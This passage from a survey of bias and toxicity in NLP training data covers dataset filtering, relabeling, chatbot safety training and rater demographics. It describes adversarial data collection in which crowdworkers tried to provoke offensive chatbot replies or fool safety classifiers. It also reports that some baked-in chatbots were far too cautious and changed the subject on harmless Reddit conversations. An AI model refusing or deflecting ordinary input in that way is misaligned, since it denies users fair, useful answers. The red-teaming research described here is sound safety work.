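Zhou and colleagues used the second collection, which had about 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 non-toxic ones after they discarded spam. They tried two kinds of filter, including AFLite, which repeatedly deletes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably.

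The other was data maps, from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. A data map records how a model's opinion of each example changes during training. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, it notes the probability *p* that the model gives to the example's label. From *E* epochs, it computes two numbers:

confidence = μ = (1/E) Σ p

variability = √( Σ (p − μ)² / E )

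Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy, those with low confidence and low variability are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Here are three invented cases:

| Tweet | Label | *p* after each of four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You disgusting liar | toxic | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.03 | easy |
| Stop crying, you big baby | toxic | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | ambiguous |
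| I saw his ass yesterday | non-toxic | 0.06, 0.10, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | hard |

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard examples are often mislabeled. But the third example in the table is labeled correctly, and it is hard because the model has learned a bias. If a rater had wrongly labeled the tweet toxic and the model's prediction had stayed the same, the model's confidence in that label would be 0.92, and the mislabeled example would count as easy.

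Results on WinoGrande gave good reason to try data maps. Swayamdipta and colleagues used them to select the most ambiguous third of the questions, trained RoBERTa on that third, and tested it on an older set of similar questions. It scored 87.6 percent, compared with 86.6 percent after training on a third chosen by AFLite and 86.0 percent after training on all the questions.

Zhou and colleagues made five subsets of the tweets: one with AFLite, one from each of the three regions of the data map, and one at random. Each had a third of the training data and kept the original proportion of toxic tweets. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each subset.

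They also tried a method that deletes nothing but requires someone to name the bias first. It trains RoBERTa together with a simple bias-only model, which sees only how often a tweet contains certain words, or only its estimated dialect. The prediction during training combines the two:

combined prediction = softmax( log p + g log b )

Here *p* is RoBERTa's probabilities, *b* is the bias-only model's, *g* is a learned weight, and softmax rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a toxic tweet contains a swear word and the bias-only model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9. With *g* at 1, the combined probability is also 0.9 if RoBERTa's is 0.5. Raising RoBERTa's probability to 0.9 would lower the loss by 0.59 if it trained alone, but by only 0.09 here, so training does less to make RoBERTa associate swearing with toxicity. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model.

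### How filtering changed the data

Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly toxic labels correlated with three sets of words and with dialect. The first set contains neutral identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". The second contains slurs and other identity terms that can be offensive, including some that the groups they refer to have reclaimed. The third contains swear words.

| Training data | Neutral identity terms | Slurs and similar terms | Swear words | African American English |
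|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.045 | 0.264 | 0.672 | 0.408 |
| Random third | 0.035 | 0.260 | 0.668 | 0.403 |
| AFLite | 0.043 | 0.246 | 0.602 | 0.358 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 0.197 | 0.584 | 0.297 |
| Hard third | 0.008 | 0.185 | 0.585 | 0.288 |
| Easy third | 0.077 | 0.366 | 0.772 | 0.535 |

AFLite lowered the correlation for swear words only from 0.672 to 0.602. The ambiguous and hard thirds did slightly better, at 0.584 and 0.585. AFLite left the association with neutral identity terms almost unchanged. It did worse there than random deletion, but the difference could be due to chance. Random deletion has no systematic effect, so its drop from 0.045 to 0.035 was itself chance.

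The right correlation between swear words and toxicity labels is also unclear. Many tweets that contain swear words are abusive, so a correlation of zero would be as wrong as one that is too high. Zero is easier to defend for dialect, provided that speakers of both dialects are equally likely to write something abusive.

### What the classifiers learned

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic tweets that it flags as toxic. The table shows this rate for tweets that contain each kind of word and for tweets in African American English, averaged over three training runs. The three rows directly above the random third are the ensembles, each named after the input to its bias-only model.

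| Training | Accuracy (%) | Neutral identity terms (%) | Swear words (%) | African American English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.2 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Ensemble, swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 | 43.7 | not reported |
| Ensemble, all three word groups | 90.4 | 11.2 | 44.6 | not reported |
| Ensemble, dialect | not reported | not reported | not reported | 16.1 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 67.2 | 16.7 |
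| AFLite | 93.9 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 16.8 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3 | 7.4 | 64.4 | 16.0 |
| Hard third | 94.5 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| Easy third | 94.0 | 5.9 | 60.3 | 19.5 |

AFLite weakened the link between dialect and toxicity in the data, but a classifier trained on the subset it selected was just as likely as the original classifier to flag harmless tweets in African American English. It was slightly more likely to flag harmless tweets containing swear words or identity terms. The hardest third of the data was the only subset that noticeably reduced dialect bias.

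The easy third shows even more clearly that correlations in the data poorly predict a classifier's behavior. It had the strongest correlation between swear words and toxicity, but the classifier trained on it had the lowest false-positive rate for swear words of all the classifiers trained on filtered subsets.

The ensembles reduced the false positive rate for swear words by about 20 points but lowered accuracy by about four points. Zhou and colleagues also measured false positives for slurs and similar terms, and most of the classifiers had a rate of 85.7 percent. The rates for these terms are consistent with a sample of just 14 non-toxic tweets, with most classifiers flagging 12, so they are weak evidence about any method.

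The classifiers were also poor at recognizing abuse that contained no swearing, such as the remark that French people who make cheese smell. The ensembles recognized such abuse better than ordinarily trained classifiers did, but training on the filtered data did not help.

The researchers ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, to test whether classifiers with less bias against the dialect were also less biased against Black users. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the test assumes that Black and white users write toxic tweets equally often.

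| Training | Flagged, white authors (%) | Flagged, African American authors (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 7.2 | 12.6 | 1.74 |
| Ensemble, dialect | 7.5 | 12.6 | 1.67 |
| Random third | 8.3 | 13.2 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 7.3 | 11.6 | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 6.8 | 12.2 | 1.80 |
| Hard third | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1.84 |
| Easy third | 8.5 | 16.3 | 1.94 |

AFLite's ratio is better than the original classifier's but almost the same as the random third's. Zhou and colleagues were surprised that the hard third, the best subset for dialect, had a higher ratio than the original data. This is apparently because the classifier trained on it flagged fewer tweets by both groups, with a larger reduction for white authors (12 percent) than for African American ones (7 percent). Its lower false-positive rate for African American English may therefore come partly from flagging less in general.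 The corresponding rate for white-aligned English would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it.

### Why deletion leaves the prejudice in place

In SNLI, most individual labels were right and only their distribution was skewed, so deleting examples could help. But when a rater calls a harmless tweet toxic because of its dialect, the label itself is wrong, and deleting examples doesn't correct it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless tweets in African American English and raters have labeled 300 of them toxic. A filter deletes 670 of the tweets, including 240 of the mislabeled ones because the dialect makes their label easy to predict. Of the 330 that remain, 60 are still wrongly labeled toxic, so the error rate falls from 30 percent to 18. The filter kept those 60 because their labels were hard to predict, which the method uses as a measure of quality.

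The test data have the same fault. Zhou and colleagues found many questionable labels there, apparently including a toxic label on a tweet about being annoying enough to "piss myself off". A classifier that correctly labels such a tweet non-toxic is marked wrong, which lowers its measured accuracy. The false-positive rates are affected too, because they count only tweets that raters labeled non-toxic. If raters wrongly labeled a harmless tweet toxic, a classifier that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

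### Changing the labels instead

Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting labels. They assumed that a tweet should have the same label in African American English as in white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the African American English tweets into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier labeled its translation non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 African American English tweets labeled toxic, about 12 percent.

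The classifier trained on the corrected data had a false-positive rate of 12.7 percent for African American English, compared with 16.8 percent for the one trained on the original data. Its F1 score for toxic tweets fell from 92.3 to 91.6, though some of that loss may be due to wrong labels in the test data. It flagged 10.6 percent of tweets by African American authors and 6.9 percent of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.53. The share of tweets flagged fell by 16 percent for African American authors and 4 percent for white authors.

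The paper concludes that relabeling is much more effective than the automatic methods. This is fair for AFLite, which brought no improvement on the dialect test. Training on only the hard third of the data came within a point of relabeling on that test and gave a higher F1 score, but it did not narrow the racial gap.

Relabeling also has weaknesses. GPT-3 had probably seen little of the dialect, and a translation can remove an insult along with the dialect. In one of the paper's examples, the translation leaves out a swear word and the label changes. The classifiers that judged the translations were also trained on the original labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 percent on average. The researchers strongly advise against using the method in real applications and recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the data.

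All the changes also went in one direction, from toxic to non-toxic. This is bound to make a classifier more lenient toward African American English, and the paper doesn't report how much real abuse in the dialect the new classifier missed. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, warn about this kind of repair, because a detector that is less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection. (Two of the three work for a company whose name appears on the paper, Tuteliq.)

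The main results also come from one dataset. Zhou and colleagues tested AFLite on the other dataset that Sap and colleagues had studied, in which 83 percent of the tweets were toxic. AFLite slightly raised the correlations of toxicity with swear words and with dialect in that dataset, and more than 99 percent of the tweets in the easy subset were toxic. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the tweets were collected.

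Adversarial learning is another option, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020) trained a classifier to hide dialect from a second model and reported substantially fewer false positives for African American English. Zhou and colleagues described the improvement in fairness as small and left the method out. Iftimie and Zinn (*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020 and released in 2025) found that two such methods hardly changed the gap between dialects on the same tweets. The methods worked better once both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training data.

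### Later evidence on deleting and relabeling

Zhou and colleagues relabeled the 954 tweets but didn't test deleting them instead. That comparison would have shown whether the new labels helped or whether removing the old ones was enough. No later study seems to have made this comparison for dialect and toxicity, but two studies from 2025 are relevant.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models on medical images and tables of personal data. They either removed a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of its positive labels to negative, then measured how much more often the model recognized true positives in the advantaged group. With chest X-rays, the gap between men and women was 1 percentage point with the original data, 6 points with no women in the training data and 9 points with a fifth of the women's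 positive labels changed to negative.

When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving the whole group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons than including it did. Most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving a group out. The evidence that wrong labels do more harm than missing examples is stronger. It suggests that deleting the prejudiced labels specifically could help, but AFLite cannot recognize them.

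Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, directly compared removing examples with relabeling them, using data in which people or models had chosen the better of two answers by an AI assistant. Their most successful method used six reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. If more than half predicted that people would prefer the other answer, the researchers either removed the example or reversed the choice. They then trained Llama 3 on the resulting data and scored its answers with another reward model.

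| Dataset | No cleaning | Doubtful examples removed | Doubtful choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing choices worked better than reversing them on all four datasets. Yeh and Li explain that reversing a choice helps only if the rater picked the wrong answer. It does nothing when both answers are harmful or the question is too vague, and it makes correct choices wrong. This doesn't contradict the result on tweets, where there was a specific reason to suspect the labels and a wrong "toxic" label could only become "non-toxic". Yeh and Li also measured the general quality of answers, not bias against any group.

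Their method could even add such a bias, because the reward models that vote may have one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on African American English than on the English associated with white Americans, and often preferred the latter. If people preferred an answer in African American English but the reward models scored the other answer higher, the method would delete the example.

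The filters that developers use on web text show a similar pattern. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in white-aligned English. Some of that text may have been worth removing. In a related web collection, human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts that the dialect detector was most confident about, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. There is less doubt about the dialect in transcripts of real conversations. Most of the filters were more likely to keep these than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

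## Removing offensive examples from a chatbot's training data

A chatbot trained on Reddit learns insults, and the obvious remedy is to delete the offensive examples before training. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compares this remedy with several alternatives. Most of its results are for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. It tests the deletion methods only on 400-million-parameter models, because each version had to be trained on Reddit from scratch, which would have taken too much compute at the larger size.

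The evaluation had three parts. A safety classifier flagged offensive replies to conversations from Reddit and ConvAI2. Crowdworkers compared each model with the original BlenderBot and chose the one they would rather talk to for a long time. In the adversarial test, people judged each model's next reply in 180 conversations that crowdworkers had steered toward an offensive answer.

### Filtering by utterance and by author

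Utterance filtering deletes a training example if the classifier flags either the reply or the context before it. Author filtering deletes everything by anyone whose posts trigger the classifier more than 12 percent of the time. Utterance filtering kept 70 percent of the Reddit data, and author filtering kept 30 percent.

| Reddit data used | Flagged replies before fine-tuning (%) | Flagged replies after fine-tuning (%) |
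|---|---|---|
| All | 15.9 | not reported |
| Author filtering | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Utterance filtering | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Before fine-tuning, utterance filtering worked much better than author filtering, although it deleted less than half as much. Xu and colleagues conclude that many people who are usually civil occasionally write something offensive. Suppose one user has 13 flagged posts out of 100 and another has 11. Author filtering deletes all 100 posts by the first user, including 87 harmless ones, and keeps all 11 offensive posts by the second. Its limit on flagged posts is also strict for Reddit, where a classifier flagged 16.5 percent of the human replies in the test data.

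Fine-tuning on crowdsourced conversations nearly erased the difference between the two filters. It is unclear how much either filter still helped after fine-tuning, because there is no figure for an unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 percent after fine-tuning, which suggests some lasting benefit, but its size is very different. The scores may also overstate the filters' benefit, because the classifiers used for filtering and for testing were trained on overlapping data. The filtered models were not judged by human evaluators or given the adversarial test.

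### Safety tokens and baked-in replies

Control tokens can mark a reply as safe or unsafe, just as they marked gendered words in LIGHT. In a 400-million-parameter model, using the safe token cut the share of replies that the classifier flagged from 16.1 to 6.1 percent. This works about as well as utterance filtering and doesn't delete any training data. But the model also learns to follow the unsafe token, and the classifier flagged 74.4 percent of the replies generated with it. A token for a calm style did better than the safe token in the automatic test, at 3.8 percent, but made no improvement in the adversarial test.

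"Baked-in" training keeps the offensive context and replaces the reply. If someone writes that they hate everyone and gets a hateful reply, utterance filtering deletes the exchange, while baked-in training keeps the remark and teaches the chatbot to respond with a bland apology or a change of subject. The new subject is drawn at random from 1,087 topics that people had judged safe. The classifier is needed only to prepare the training data, so nobody can make the finished chatbot unsafe by switching the classifier off.

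The table gives the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The last two rows are for the original BlenderBot with a separate classifier that checks both sides of the conversation and changes the subject when it finds something offensive.

| Method | Flagged replies to Reddit (%) | Acceptable replies in adversarial test (%) | Preferred to original BlenderBot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 10.0 | 55.0 | – |
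| Token for no gendered words | 5.3 | 55.6 | 50 |
| Safety token, added in fine-tuning | 8.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Baked-in apology, added in fine-tuning | 1.8 | not reported | 40 |
| Baked-in change of subject, added in fine-tuning | 0.9 | 75.6 | 46 |
| Baked-in change of subject, from pretraining on | 0.1 | 68.3 | 45 |
| Separate classifier | not reported | 87.2 | 45 |
| Separate classifier trained on adversarial conversations | not reported | 94.4 | 47 |

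Only the apology made the chatbot significantly less engaging. The baked-in models' very low rates on Reddit are less impressive than they look, because the fine-tuned model changed the subject in 66 percent of those conversations and the model trained from scratch did so in 97 percent. Utterance filtering found something offensive in only 30 percent of the Reddit examples, so both models were far too cautious. They almost never changed the subject in ordinary chats with crowdworkers, which explains why the crowdworkers didn't find them significantly less engaging.

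Xu and colleagues did not check which harmless remarks made the chatbot change the subject. This matters for social bias because toxicity classifiers tend to flag African American English and mentions of some identities. A chatbot trained on their labels could learn to change the subject whenever a user says he is gay, which would be unequal treatment even if the reply were polite.

The token for no gendered words roughly halved both gendered words and flagged replies on Reddit. It had no real effect in the adversarial test, but the paper acknowledges that this may be the wrong test for it and still recommends using the token. Such a token can do little about a stereotype expressed without gendered words. In one test conversation, for example, a person wrote that women belong in the home, and the original BlenderBot answered, "They sure do," which the token would permit. The baked-in model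 suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus instead.

### Is it enough to clean the crowdworkers' text?

Xu and colleagues argue that developers have to filter the pretraining data. Crowdsourced conversations are often clean already, and a model fine-tuned on them can still retain offensive language from the Reddit data it was pretrained on.

Their results support the first half of this argument, that clean fine-tuning data is not enough. Fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' conversations helped in similar conversations, cutting BlenderBot's flagged replies from 8.1 to 1.8 percent on ConvAI2 and from 19.3 to 10.0 percent on Reddit. It gave no protection in the adversarial test, where people tried to provoke offensive replies. The share of acceptable replies there was 57.2 percent before fine-tuning and 55.0 percent after it, a difference of about four conversations.

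It is harder to say whether the Reddit pretraining data is to blame. The direct test would be to pretrain one model on filtered data and another on everything, fine-tune both in the same way, and run both through the adversarial test. In the paper's closest comparison, the model pretrained with Reddit's abuse left in, and trained to change the subject only in fine-tuning, gave acceptable replies more often (75.6 percent) than the model whose pretraining data had already been repaired (68.3 percent). With 180 conversations, that gap could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that exposure to abuse in pretraining is decisive.

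A result from the smaller models suggests that the content of the fine-tuning data matters more. After pretraining with baked-in replies, a 400-million-parameter model gave flagged replies 0.05 percent of the time, mostly because it changed the subject so often. Fine-tuning on ordinary crowdsourced conversations raised this rate to 13.2 percent, and adding enough changes of subject to the fine-tuning data lowered it to 0.2 percent. Clean conversations contain almost no examples of how to answer an insult, so a model fine-tuned on them can lose what it had learned about answering one.

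### Does a sheltered model copy abuse?

Xu and colleagues also warn against filtering too thoroughly. Chatbots often repeat parts of the user's last message, so one trained without any offensive examples might repeat offensive language too. The tendency to copy is well documented, but Xu and colleagues do not test whether filtering makes it worse.

Training a chatbot on offensive examples doesn't stop it from repeating a user's offensive remarks. When a person in the adversarial test called old people gross, the unfiltered BlenderBot replied, "Old people are gross, I agree."

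Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a given level of toxicity. They then had each model continue the same prompts 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

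| Documents kept | After toxic prompts (%) | After harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 44 |
| 85% | 63 | 28 |
| 57% | 56 | 20 |
| 22% | 41 | 17 |
| All, with a classifier choosing among outputs | 31 | 5 |

The figures for toxic prompts fall by more than half as the filter gets stricter. They would be expected to rise if models trained on filtered data mainly copied abuse from the prompt. Perspective both filtered the data and scored the continuations, which exaggerates the benefit, but human ratings also improved. These models continue web text instead of answering a person, so a chatbot might still copy abuse, but the result makes copying an unconvincing reason not to filter. The last row is a better argument against relying on filtering alone, since checking the outputs of a model trained on unfiltered data worked better than deleting 78 percent of the training documents.

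A chatbot can also endorse abuse without repeating it. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected replies from DialoGPT, whose developers had removed Reddit threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. The filter reduced swearing, with profanity in only 3 percent of DialoGPT's offensive replies, compared with 66 percent of Reddit users'. But DialoGPT was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Reddit users were more than three times as likely, perhaps because people who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to answer it.

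A list of offensive phrases can't catch a reply like "I agree" to an offensive comment. Utterance filtering can, if the classifier flags the comment, but it would also delete any reply that objected to the comment, leaving the model with no examples of either response. Baheti and colleagues tried to control agreement directly, and their best model agreed with offensive comments 19 percent less often than the baseline.

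*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of about 11,000 exchanges in which every reply is harmless by itself, but some are harmful in context, such as "I think so" after a racist claim. Existing safety tools did badly on this dataset, so a filter that relies on such tools will leave many of the harmful exchanges in the training data.

### Paying people to break the system

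A filter depends on its classifier, and classifiers trained on ordinary comments miss many offensive messages. In adversarial data collection, researchers pay people to find messages that the classifier misses. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The team retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the process, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

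The table shows F1 scores for recognizing offensive messages.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The first classifier scored zero on the adversarial test by design, because the test included only messages that had got past it. Training on adversarial messages helped far more against new ones than training on the same number of ordinary messages, but it lowered scores on the other tests by a few points. Workers also found the system harder to fool over time. Their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

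The challenge led workers to target protected groups more often. In samples of 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial messages, the number targeting a protected group rose from 16 to 25, while the number involving bullying fell from 60 to 28. The safe examples all came from ConvAI2, where strangers chat about their hobbies and families. If those strangers seldom mention religion or ethnicity, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of abuse. This error would be both an annotation artifact and a social bias, and it would come from combining two sources that each look reasonable.

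Xu and colleagues built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset by having workers attack a chatbot instead of a classifier. Each worker held a 14-turn conversation, tried to get the chatbot to reply offensively, and marked each reply as safe or not. Three other workers checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40 percent of the utterances are offensive, and the chatbots produced a third of those. Since safe and offensive utterances come from the same conversations, a classifier can't separate them just by recognizing the source.

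Adding this data to a classifier's training raised its F1 score on such conversations from 60.7 to 80.8 and lowered its scores on older tests by at most about two points. With the new classifier, BlenderBot gave acceptable replies 94.4 percent of the time in the adversarial test, up from 87.2 percent with the older one. It also changed the subject less often in ordinary conversations, in 0.3 percent of replies instead of 2.6 percent.

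The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older classifier. The 180 test conversations came from attacks on six chatbots, including BlenderBot with the older classifier, but nobody had yet attacked the version with the new classifier. Adversarially filtered tests have the same weakness.

The workers who wrote this data had their own biases. All were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues call the resulting viewpoint narrow and Western-centric. Several workers also had to agree on each test example, which could exclude remarks that offend only a minority. Workers who did well at provoking the chatbot in their first conversation tended to come back and do more. The researchers welcome this as efficient, but it means these workers wrote a disproportionate share of the data, and the classifier may be learning their habits.

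### What filters delete along with the abuse

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Three steer the model's output or choose among several outputs. The fourth, fine-tuning the model on comments labeled nontoxic, is the closest to cleaning its training data.

All four methods reduced GPT-2's toxicity. But fine-tuning and the two steering methods also made the model assign lower probability to harmless text, especially tweets in African American English and tweets with words like "gay" or "Muslim". With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that all four modified models strayed from the topic more than the original GPT-2 did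 when continuing a tweet in African American English.

According to the paper, biased toxicity labels leave too little of the dialect in the "nontoxic" comments. A model fine-tuned on those comments unlearns both the dialect and the insults.

Welbl and colleagues found the same side effect in models trained on filtered web text. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. A chatbot built on such a model may be polite to everyone but handle some users' language less well.

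How much a filter removes depends a good deal on its design. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that name real people. A list of sexual words that C4's developers had used removed 4.2 percent of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3 percent of those naming Western men. For women and men with roots in formerly colonized countries, the figures were 3.0 and 1.6 percent. Perspective removed only 0.13 percent of the sentences naming Western women and 0.11 percent of those naming Western men. The people named did not necessarily write these sentences, so the figures don't measure the filters' effect on dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only vaguely, which makes it hard to know how common such losses are.

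In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether the deletions were justified. The students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Still, some of the flags were plainly mistaken, such as one on a sentence that praises two film characters, one of them a drag queen who seems to stand in for an activist.

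### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

More recently, researchers have asked whether developers should remove toxic text from pretraining at all, given that nearly every model now gets further training afterward. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already found that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce it but also worse at recognizing it. In one of its experiments, a filter that removed 9 percent of a large text collection lowered measures of toxic output by an average of 18 percent and measures of recognition by only 1 percent.

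In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
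|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but with every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained without it. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity mixed up with unrelated concepts. With more examples, it represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering, which shifts the model's internal activity while it generates text, can suppress toxicity without disturbing much else. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up 10 to 15 percent of the training data, then shrank as the share rose.

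Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether to filter, but that claim is too strong for evidence from small models and a single source of toxic text. The size of the benefit also depends on the training that follows. With fine-tuning on good examples, the method closest to BlenderBot's training on crowdsourced conversations, the 4chan text lowered toxicity by less than two points. With direct preference optimization, it lowered toxicity by eleven points, perhaps because that method shows the model a worse answer next to a better one. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, so a model that learned to avoid a dialect Perspective rates as toxic would also look less toxic.

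*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering works well against dangerous biological knowledge, even when somebody later tampers with the model. It notes that filtering has not given the same lasting protection against toxicity, and that filtered models have sometimes been easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. This difference makes sense, because a model can form an insult from ordinary words but can't easily work out a laboratory method that it has never read about.

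*Safety Pretraining* (2025) extends the idea of baked-in training by using a language model to rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In one format, a parent discusses the material with a child and explains why it is sensitive. BlenderBot learned only to change the topic, whereas the rewritten text keeps the subject in the training data and explains why it needs care. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), such data helps more when added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through than when added later.

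Another option is to remove single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this suppressed medical knowledge just as well and did less damage to other abilities. They did not test it on toxicity. It might keep much of the harmless text around a slur, but a classifier biased against a dialect would still delete that dialect's words.

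Developers still need to be careful with the data they use after pretraining. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that mixing a small share of unsafe examples into otherwise harmless training data raised the rate of unsafe answers in all three models it tested. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate on one set of toxic prompts rose from 32.0 to 40.7 percent. Developers continue to combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining data, then training a separate copy of the model on safety examples and merging what it learned into the final version.

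## Conversations and ratings collected for AI assistants

Crowdworkers wrote both sides of every conversation in LIGHT and Persona-Chat. For general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, people mostly write requests and rate replies from a language model. A stereotype can therefore get into the training data without anyone typing it, if people prefer the reply that contains it.

Developers use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a preference model, or reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would choose. They then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. The preference model also scores replies on subjects the raters never saw, so the tastes of a few raters can affect the assistant's replies well beyond the conversations they rated.

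### The people and their instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the data used to train an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) presents a public alternative written by volunteers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023) and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) present datasets whose main purpose is to show how much raters disagree.

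| Data | People | What they did | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom produced some 80% of the data | Talked to a model and chose the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two replies | Language models |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 unpaid volunteers | Wrote requests and replies, then labeled and ranked them | Mostly volunteers |
| DICES-350 | 123 raters in the US | Answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 finished conversations | A chatbot |
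| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries | Answered a survey, held 8,011 conversations and scored the replies | 21 language models |

Anthropic's workers saw two replies at each step of a conversation. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to elicit harmful replies, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so about 20 people largely determined the definitions. Geva and colleagues had shown that a model can learn the habits of a few prolific writers, and a preference model may likewise learn the tastes of a few prolific raters.

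A choice between two replies also carries little information. Suppose one reply is rude and the other is polite but assumes that a nurse is a woman. A worker may reasonably mark the rude one as more harmful, but the preference model then learns only that the polite reply, including its stereotype, was better.

OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards instead of money. In a survey, 89.1 percent identified as male, and their median age was 26. The exact figures may not hold for the whole group, because the survey drew only 270 answers, equal to about 2 percent of the contributors, and the organizers had announced it on the project's Discord chat server. A small number of heavy users also wrote a large share of the text, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably overrepresents these users' values and interests. Moderators removed abuse, and a toxicity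 detector gave the deleted messages an average score of 0.65 percent for attacks on an identity, compared with 0.12 percent for the messages that stayed. But moderation, like the checks on LIGHT, could easily miss a politely worded stereotype.

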